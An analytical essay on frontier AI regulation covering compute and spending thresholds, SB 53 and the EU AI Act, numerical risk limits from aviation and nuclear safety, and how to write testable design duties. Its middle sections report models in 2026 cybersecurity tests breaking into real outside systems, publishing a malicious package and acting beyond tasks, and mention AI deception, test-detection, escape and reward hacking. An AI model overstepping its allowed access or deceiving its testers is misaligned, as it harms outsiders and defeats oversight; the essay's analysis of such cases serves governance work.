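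The policy analyst Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan doubt that such rules impose only a light burden. Their paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) examines a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. The bill counted minor decisions leading up to the final one, so an employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement.

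Their other objection matters more for catastrophes. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, the defect is there before any customer receives the model, and customers have little chance of finding it, just as a driver has little chance of finding a faulty brake hose. And someone who wants to start an epidemic will ignore a rule about how models may be used.

Rules on finished systems more directly cover what causes the harm. London and Danks wanted regulators to evaluate a delivery truck again when its owner sent it somewhere new. Similarly, a model working as an agent with an ordering account poses a different hazard from the same model in a chat window. Several models can also work as one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing power to train.

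Regulating the whole system is difficult because knowledge of it is split between companies. The software firm that assembles the system knows which accounts it connected but can't inspect how the model was trained, and the model's developer may never learn what the firm built. A rule on systems therefore works best when it covers things the assembler controls, such as a spending limit on the ordering account.

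### The case for regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large AI developers as companies. They argue against targeting models mainly because legislators would need a measurable property to decide which models count, and the usual choice, the computing power used in training, is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger.

They illustrate this with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. OpenAI then released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models also improve when given more computing power while answering,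 which a threshold based on training doesn't measure.

Even counting the operations used to train a model is difficult, because developers restart failed training runs and use existing models to write training data for new ones. A statute has to specify whether to include those operations. If two states set different rules, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might hire a saboteur or let a foreign government steal an algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company that owns a very capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Combining the two might be dangerous, even though neither is especially alarming alone.

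They compare AI companies to banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a pill doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI system, like a bank, needs constant monitoring. Supervising the company also means that nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The developer could report on any dangerous capabilities it had found, both at regular intervals and before any major decision that might add to them.

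Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A developer might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control. Such a scheme would also be easy to spot because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

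### When the danger spreads to smaller companies

Defenders of rules on models can reply that a pathogen is just as deadly if the model that helped design it came from a small company. For the same reason, drug regulators don't exempt small manufacturers. A university, a start-up or anyone who downloads an open-weight model may later have capabilities that only the richest developers have today, and a spending threshold wouldn't cover any of them.

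Ball and Ramakrishnan answer this objection by saying that the leading companies will still pose distinctive risks that need their own rules. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, and they worry that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

Rules on companies are incomplete, as the reply shows, but they are still useful. As long as only the largest developers can build a model with a given dangerous capability, supervising those developers covers the danger. Once others catch up, the law needs a second rule that applies to any model with that capability, whoever made it. Legislators would do well to write the second rule early, because they may not get much warning before that happens.

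### Compute, revenue and tested capability

Most current laws combine a model threshold with a company threshold. Under SB 53, a frontier model is trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, and a large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a transparency report for each model they release. Those who meet only the compute threshold must provide a shorter report, according to the California State Assembly.

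New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws too, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. In Congress, the bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years is called the Great American AI Act. It also uses 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but a company needs more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. (The draft also drops SB 53's condition that a catastrophe come from a single incident.)

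The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and models in this category have the heaviest duties of any general-purpose models. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

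Revenue thresholds exempt small firms, but they can also miss a dangerous developer that has no sales. A company could raise $5 billion from investors and spend it on AI that improves itself, without selling anything. In California it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. The federal draft would not cover it, however much computing power it used. A spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would cover it in its first year.

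A law could cover developers whose systems show dangerous capabilities in tests. This would directly target what legislators care about, but it would also give developers a reason not to run the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties may first appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which properties to look for.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement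 learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so a legal threshold based on loss alone would miss whatever that stage adds.

A better arrangement is to use a crude training-compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which other duties apply. Developers then can't avoid those duties by choosing not to test. The threshold still has to cover the right companies and models, and recent evidence suggests that 10²⁶ operations may not.

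### Claude models below the California threshold

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and later modifications as well as the original training run, but because the figure already includes reinforcement learning, counting it does not bring these models under the law.

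Anthropic hasn't published a list of which models fall below the compute threshold. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 do, and that the more powerful Mythos and Fable models exceed it. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer because of its largest models, but many of its other products are not legally frontier models.

The table applies the main definitions to a hypothetical model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the California threshold.

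| Law or proposal | Is the model covered? | Is its developer covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, by presumption | Yes, for that model |
| SB 53 | No | Only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | No | Only on the same condition, and with revenue above $50 million |
| Michigan House Bill 4668 | No compute threshold | Yes, if it spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on one model |
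| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger | No compute threshold | Yes, if it spends over $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research |

The Michigan figures come from the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a proposed California ballot measure would also regulate companies, with a new commission overseeing those that do substantial AI research in the state and meet certain scale thresholds.

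The gap in SB 53 exempts a company like Anthropic only in part. The company must still publish a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. The law requires no transparency report for its other models, though the company may publish one anyway. SB 53 requires neither document from a rival that has never used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, even if the rival's best model is just as capable as one of the Claude models that advanced the frontier.

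A spending threshold would be much harder to stay under. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's computing and infrastructure costs came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would pass Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion trigger if even a fortieth of the money went to research. But it spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, so it might not have met the trigger then.

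The gap will probably widen. Suppose a model today takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and developers learn to train models three times as efficiently. A new developer could then match it with exactly 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 covers only models that took more. Any further improvement would put a model of that capability below the threshold. Nesov uses similar numbers for Fable 5.0, but they are guesses.

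California's legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' objections, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covers. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department could recommend a lower compute threshold, but that would bring in more models that pose little danger. It could also recommend covering any model that performs about as well as one already above the threshold. This would fit the evidence from Anthropic better, though someone would have to choose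 the tests and keep them current.

### Harm before release

Even a perfect definition of the covered systems is of limited use if the duties begin too late. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa 2023), published by the research group AI Impacts, criticizes what it calls the product safety model, in which a company builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. The paper gives two reasons why this isn't enough. Nobody can reliably tell from examining a finished AI how it will behave after release, which matters most for approval. AI can also do serious harm while its developer is still building and testing it.

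A car with bad brakes is mostly harmless to the public until it reaches a public road, but Korzekwa argued that an advanced AI might escape the laboratory on its own by exploiting a flaw in its computers or manipulating the staff. His evidence at the time was indirect, such as a game-playing program that had exploited a bug to raise its score. Since then, several developers have reported models breaking into real outside systems during tests.

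In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. The models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure what they were capable of. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

Two days after that disclosure, Anthropic began to review its own tests, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). It found three incidents. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity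 incidents* (2026) explains that in all four, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Meta and Google have confirmed similar intrusions by their own models.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). All the runs came from one evaluation with the usual safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often a released model would do the same.

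These incidents confirm Korzekwa's basic claim that a model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it. They are weaker evidence for his larger fear that an AI could escape in order to gain influence. In Anthropic's cases, a configuration error let the models out, and they were pursuing their assigned tasks. The harm was also far below any legal definition of catastrophe. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also faults the models for motivated reasoning and for their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A more capable model with the same faults could do more damage after the same configuration error.

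The tests created the danger, because evaluators had removed the safeguards to see what the models could do. A law that requires tests for dangerous capabilities but does not address how evaluators contain the models could therefore increase the risk it is meant to reduce.

Korzekwa's criticism applies better to consumer law, where most duties depend on a product being sold, than to product law as a whole. American drug companies, for example, need permission before they test a new drug on people. Korzekwa also accepts that rules like those for product safety might be useful alongside others, especially early on. So a legislator can keep the product model but must start the duties earlier than a consumer agency usually would.

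### Laws that reach internal use

SB 53 covers a developer once it begins training a model for which it intends to use enough computing power to meet the law's threshold, even if the model is never released. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and they must send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk. The Great American AI Act would require similar planning and create a confidential way to report catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Act's planning requirements closely follow the state laws.

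These duties would not necessarily have prevented the 2026 incidents. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but, as the California State Assembly points out, doesn't set a standard for doing so. A developer could describe weak isolation for its tests and still comply. And if Nesov is right about Opus 4.6, the model in the January incident didn't meet the compute threshold for a frontier model under California law.

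Recommendations released in November 2026 call for California to set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Becker and Bauer-Kahan bills would also apply to models before release.

European law is less clear. It is disputed whether the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release covers the tests in which models broke into outside systems. The argument for exemption is that the developers were testing, and that testing before release is largely meant to find dangerous behavior while few people are exposed to it. If the Act applied in full to every test, developers might run fewer of them.

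But the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather reliable data. A developer can argue that its test was meant to be a simulation and that an accidental internet connection didn't change that. A regulator can answer that the models entered the systems of real companies. On the wording alone, the developer seems to have the better argument, because the definition describes a planned trial.

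The regulator has a stronger argument if the model was already on the European market during the test, since the exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market. The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development, as well as from sale and use. This duty may not apply to a model that never reaches the market. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the duties for models should not apply when a model is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

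Legislators could encourage testing without excusing break-ins by exempting tests only while the model is isolated from outside systems. A developer that connected a model to the internet, deliberately or by mistake, would have the same duties as if it had released the model.

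## Setting how much risk is acceptable

After legislators decide which developers have duties and when those duties begin, someone must still decide how safe an AI system has to be. Consumer law sets the standard with words such as "unreasonable", which judges could apply to lawnmowers because they had injury figures. Accidents involving aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works are too rare to provide similar figures, and many regulators in those industries have set numerical limits instead.

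### One in a billion flight hours

American rules require any catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", meaning nobody expects it to happen during the working life of all aircraft of that type. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) translates this term, and the milder terms for less severe failures, into approximate probabilities.

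| Effect of the failure on passengers | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

"Multiple" here means two or more, so aviation's catastrophes start well below those in the AI laws.

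The limit applies to each type of failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the underlying aim is less than one accident in 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, each can have only a hundredth of that risk. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million hours. A single failure type exactly at the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that fleet, but a hundred such failure types together would cause about nine crashes.

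The FAA treats a calculated probability of failure within its limit as some evidence of safety, but not necessarily enough. Manufacturers must also assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the aircraft would survive. The FAA doesn't ask for the calculation for emergency exits and emergency lighting, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out the probabilities. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

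### Nuclear goals and British limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims for no more than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, a goal its staff cited in a 1997 paper. A hundred reactors that just met the goal would have one such accident a century, on average. Core damage may not kill anyone if the containment building holds. The commission also proposed limiting the chance of a large release of radioactive material to one in a million per year, but its staff had trouble developing this limit into a guideline, according to a 1998 NRC paper. The NRC had earlier told its staff to use the safety goals when writing general rules and not when deciding on particular plants, but by 1997 the staff were drafting guidelines for those decisions too.

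Britain uses two risk limits, whereas the United States uses a single goal. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published the limits in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE would normally rule out an activity whose risk is above the upper limit, whatever its benefits, and it seldom asks for further precautions when the risk is below the lower limit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a similar pair of limits for large nuclear accidents, which it restated in a 2026 draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*.

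| Risk | Unacceptable above (per year) | Little further action below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Industrial accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | None stated |
| Nuclear accident that kills 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Between the limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting every further safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. For example, if a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people by 1 in 10,000, it prevents a tenth of a death a year on average. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008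 prices, which makes the safeguard worth £165,000 a year. The guidance also mentioned a suggestion that operators close to the upper limit should pay up to ten times the value of the benefit, or £1.65 million a year in this example.

This duty suits a technology that changes quickly, because operators have to adopt new safeguards as they become practical. It also depends on knowing what good practice is. HSE expected chemical sites to follow established good practice regardless of their risk estimates, but frontier AI developers have much less established practice to follow.

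In Britain, HSE took its figure for 50 deaths from a political decision about industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament had discussed the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. HSE calls its limits guidelines and warns against applying them rigidly. ONR's limits have no legal status and mainly help inspectors decide where to look. HSE is now reviewing its guidance on what is reasonably practicable, but HSE (2025) reports no intention of changing the principles behind the limits.

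### Limits that tighten with the harm

Suppose a regulator set a single limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, for everything that California's law counts as a catastrophe. This would allow an average of 0.1 deaths a year from a disaster that kills 1,000 people, but 800,000 a year from one that kills all 8 billion people. The limit therefore has to tighten as the harm grows, and the regulator has to decide how fast.

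The starting figure has a precedent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that British regulators treated 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people while dangerous substances are in transit. From there, a regulator could extend the limit to other disasters with a formula:

highest acceptable yearly chance = 1/10,000 × (1,000 ÷ deaths)ᵏ

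If k is 1, the limit allows the same expected deaths, 0.1 a year, for every size of disaster. If k is 2, the limit falls with the square of the harm.

| Deaths | Equal expected deaths (k = 1) | Square of the harm (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 80 billion | 1 in 640 quadrillion |

The case for equal expected deaths is that a death counts the same whether the victim dies alone or with a million others. In its now-withdrawn guidance, HSE extended the 50-death limit to other accidents by keeping expected deaths equal. HSE noted that researchers had recently questioned giving extra weight to large accidents, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths.

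The square rule can also make a developer spend money on removing the risk that would kill fewer people on average. Suppose a developer can afford to remove only one of two risks. The first is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, which is exactly at the limit. The second is a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of a million deaths, which is 100 times over the limit. The developer would have to remove the second, although removing the first would save ten times as many lives on average.

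After a chemical accident, the rest of society can still send help. A disaster that killed a million people in one country might also shut its hospitals and stop its food deliveries, so the total harm could be far more than a thousand times that of an accident that killed 1,000. Regulators can also learn from the smaller accident. These differences support a limit under which a disaster that would kill ten times as many people must be more than ten times less likely, at least if a society might not recover from it. They don't show that the permitted probability should fall with the square of the number of deaths in particular.

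Limits from other industries do not settle how much risk to accept from AI. Aviation limits get no stricter beyond two deaths, so the FAA applies the same figure to a plane with 30 seats and a plane with 500. In one survey of industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, the Swiss figure for tunnels and fixed installations. A legislator who wanted to copy another industry could therefore justify very different limits.

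For extinction, both rules give probabilities so low that no one could calculate whether a system met them. ONR handles this problem for the worst nuclear accidents by expecting operators to show that any sequence of events leading to a large or early radioactive release is either physically impossible or extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence. The equivalent for AI might be evidence that a model lacks some ability that every route to the disaster requires. That would be easier to show for today's weaker models than for a model that can outwit the people testing it.

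### Whose risk, and over what period

Aviation counts risk by the flight hour and nuclear power by the reactor-year, but AI has no obvious unit. If a regulator allowed each model a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe a year and developers released 100 models, the combined chance would be about 1 in 10,000 a year. That chance could keep rising as developers released more models, even if they all followed the rule. To avoid this, the regulator would have to set a total first and divide it, perhaps giving each developer a share, as aviation regulators did when they divided an aircraft's allowed risk among 100 possible failures.

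Dividing the risk by cause raises the same problem. Koessler and colleagues write that American rocket-launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same.

The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business year, but note that a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help. A yearly average can also obscure short periods of high risk. ONR tells its inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on averaging risk over a longer time. An AI regulator would need a similar rule for tests in which evaluators switch off a model's safeguards for a few days.

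Terrorism and cyberattacks existed before AI, so a limit on these risks would have to cover only the increase that a model causes. The size of that increase depends on what the model is compared with. If a developer may compare its new model with its rivals' models, each release adds little, but the total risk can still climb. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers might behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to.

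The campaign group Families for Safe Streets wants a relative limit on risk from driverless cars, according to Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. The cars would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse in any single setting where regulators allow them. This rule uses human driving as its baseline, but there is no such baseline for an AI takeover. A limit for each setting would still be useful for AI, because it would stop a developer from using better protection against hackers to justify a higher risk of epidemics.

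### What testing can prove

Suppose a system has gone through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest p that would still give a clean record 5 percent of the time as the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such trials. Confirming aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one plane flying nonstop.

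Aircraft makers calculate the risk of a rare failure from the failure rates of the parts. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and have no common cause of failure, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. An AI developer could try the same calculation with its safeguards. Suppose the model's training, a separate filter and a check on accounts each miss 1 harmful request in 100. If they fail independently, 1 harmful request in a million gets past all three. But a disguised request that fools the model may well fool the filter too. If the filter and the account check each miss half of the harmful requests that reach them, 1 in 400 gets past all three.

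The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and tests of AI are neither. Three million test questions generated from 100 templates may provide little more evidence than 100 questions. A trick that works once will probably work again for anyone who learns it, on any copy of the model.

Representative trials are even harder to arrange. Testers can sample ordinary use, but that sample won't represent a determined attacker, who keeps trying until something works and then uses only that. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. For the worst dangers, a fully realistic trial is unacceptable because it would require giving a model a real chance to cause the disaster.

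Tests are often far too small to establish that a failure rate is very low. Even if all 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 had been free of failures, the institute could have concluded only that the failure rate was below about 7 percent under those conditions.

Tests are much better at showing that a system is dangerous than that it is safe. A single failure in 300 trials is strong evidence that a system does not meet a failure limit of one in a million, and a regulator can act on that evidence without knowing the exact failure rate.

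Someone also has to estimate how likely a failure found in testing is to lead to a catastrophe. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask a model for help with a biological weapon, and it helps 1 in 1,000 of them. Ten people then have working instructions. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going on to kill 1,000 people, the yearly chance of such an attack is about 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the limit in the table. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the model just meets the limit. Testing can narrow down how often the model helps, but it can't show how likely someone with working instructions is to carry out an attack.

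### Thresholds for risk and thresholds for capability

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared AI with nuclear power and argued that AI developers should also have to show that the risk of disaster is below a very low limit. The comparison fairly describes what the public might expect, but it is less helpful as a guide to showing that the risk is that low, because nuclear engineers can trace how pumps and valves fail, while nobody has a comparable account of how a trained model fails.

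Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds, which state how likely a given harm may be, from capability thresholds, which state what a model may be able to do, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, before its developer must add safeguards. They recommend that developers first set risk thresholds, then estimate which capabilities would push risk above them, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds for decisions about training and release. They would treat risk thresholds as one consideration among several until risk estimates improve. If estimated risk exceeded a risk threshold, for example, the developer might have to run more tests or notify its board or the regulator.

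Starting with risk would let developers compare dangers from hacking and biology in the same unit, instead of accidentally setting a strict threshold for one and a loose threshold for the other. They would also have to commit to a limit before seeing the results, when they have less reason to decide that whatever they find is acceptable.

When Koessler and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, but no company seemed to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm it would accept. The companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, although at least one planned to change this. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them base those thresholds on capabilities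 instead of probabilities. SB 53 also lets developers choose which to use.

### The dispute over invented numbers

Critics object that any probability of an AI catastrophe would be invented, and that writing it down would make a guess look like a measurement. The weapons example supports them, since two defensible guesses gave answers that differed by a factor of 100. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this. There are few past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about terrorists. A company that needs a low estimate can also adjust its assumptions until it gets one. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one step of an attack without calculating the overall risk.

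Older industries have not solved this problem either. The 1997 NRC paper acknowledged that staff had used the nuclear safety goals without stating how confident they were in the results.

The usual reply is that a developer that refuses to state a number still accepts some risk each time it releases a model, without telling anyone, including the people who bear that risk. This justifies setting a limit, which is a choice about values that a legislature can make without data, much as ministers did for Canvey Island. But a precise limit doesn't help anyone find out whether a model meets it, so the objection to the estimates remains.

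The FAA's treatment of emergency exits suggests a way to regulate when nobody can trust the risk estimate. The legislature could still set the limit on risk, and the regulator could use it to choose capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one triggers. Developers would then have to pass tests and install safeguards, and an inspector can check both. But a capability is only a rough guide to danger, which also depends on who can use the model and how well the public can defend itself. The regulator would have to move the thresholds as these factors changed, and publish its reasons so that others could challenge its guesses.

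The regulator would also need to know which end of an uncertain estimate to act on. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a million deaths between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, and the limit is 1 in 10 million. The regulator would block the release if it acted on the high end of that range and permit it if it acted on the low end. A legislature that sets a limit without settling this leaves the most important part of the decision to whoever writes the estimate.

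## Writing the design obligations

After a legislature chooses a limit on risk, drafters have to turn it into instructions that a developer can follow and an inspector can check. These can take three forms. A principle states an aim, such as that a lawnmower must protect its user's feet, and leaves the method to the maker. A performance standard sets a result that anyone can measure. For example, an inspector pushes a foot-shaped probe under the mower, and the mower fails if the probe touches the blade. A detailed rule prescribes the design, such as a steel shield of a given thickness at the back of the mower.

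The three forms lead to much the same mower, because engineers know what a shield has to do and can watch it work, but the forms can lead developers of frontier models to do very different things.

### One duty written in three ways

California's SB 53 lists expert-level help with a biological weapon among the dangers that large developers must plan for, but it doesn't order them to prevent such help. A legislature that wanted to require prevention could write the duty in any of these hypothetical forms.

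| Form | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Principle | A developer shall take all reasonable measures to prevent its model from giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. |
| Performance standard | Before release, testers whom the regulator appoints shall make 3,000 attempts to obtain such help. The model passes if every attempt fails. |
| Detailed rule | A developer shall screen every request and answer with a filter trained on the regulator's list of pathogens, and shall close the account of any user whom the filter flags three times. |

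Under the principle, a developer could hire consultants to write 200 pages concluding that its measures are reasonable because they match those of its rivals. If the whole industry has weak safeguards, the comparison would be accurate, but the model would still help a bioterrorist. A regulator who disagreed would have to persuade a court that a careful company would have done more, perhaps without any such company to cite as an example.

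The performance standard leaves less to argue about. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 attempts to make a model answer forbidden questions all fail, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. But a developer that learns what the official questions look like can train its model to refuse those and little else. It could also make trivial changes to the model and resubmit it until it passes. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 5 percent chance of passing the test, but a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 submissions. The standard would therefore have to count failed tests as well as passed ones. The test also wouldn't show whether an attacker could succeed by splitting one forbidden question into twenty innocent-looking ones and asking them from several accounts, unless the testers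 tried that too.

The detailed rule is the easiest to inspect and the easiest to satisfy without achieving anything. A developer could install the filter but set it to flag so little that customers never notice it. The filter would not block help with a pathogen missing from the regulator's list. An inspector would find the filter running and the accounts of flagged users closed, and would have no violation to report.

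The Institute for Law & AI calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", which occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The term adapts an idea from AI research. In one example, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points by collecting the same power-ups again and again, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race. A filter is a proxy for safety, just as points were a proxy for winning.

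No wording closes all these gaps, but a drafter can use the principle to back up the other two forms. A developer that passed the official test but knew of an easy way around its safeguards would then still be breaking the law.

### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that legislators begin mostly with principles and add rules as knowledge grows. Specific rules give developers certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt to new facts and suit a regulator who is unsure which behaviour would best achieve the law's aim. Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as ends of a spectrum and would choose a point on it for each requirement, so a law could have a strict rule on one subject and a broad principle on another.

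The recommendation also calls for regulators and outside experts to closely oversee how developers comply with the principles, and for governments to urgently build up the expertise to do this. Without that oversight, a principle is roughly equivalent to the 200-page report described above.

Schuett and colleagues state the assumptions behind their advice. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices even though their incentives differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Anyone who rejects these assumptions has reason to want more rules from the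 start.

Some objections to writing design obligations are weaker than they were in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a US government testing center now has agreements to examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Governments also know more about what goes wrong. After the break-ins of 2026, a legislator could require evaluators to confirm that a test computer has no route to the internet before they switch off a model's safeguards. The rule would be cheap to follow and easy to inspect, and it would not depend on how the model was trained. In 2024, a legislator would have had no particular reason to put this precaution in a statute over dozens of other sensible ones.

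For now, the duty to prevent AI systems from helping with biological weapons is better written as a principle than as a rule that prescribes a method. Nobody has shown that any one filter or training method works against a determined attacker, so such a rule would probably write the wrong method into law. Official tests would serve as evidence of whether the developer has met the duty.

### Essential requirements and technical standards in Europe

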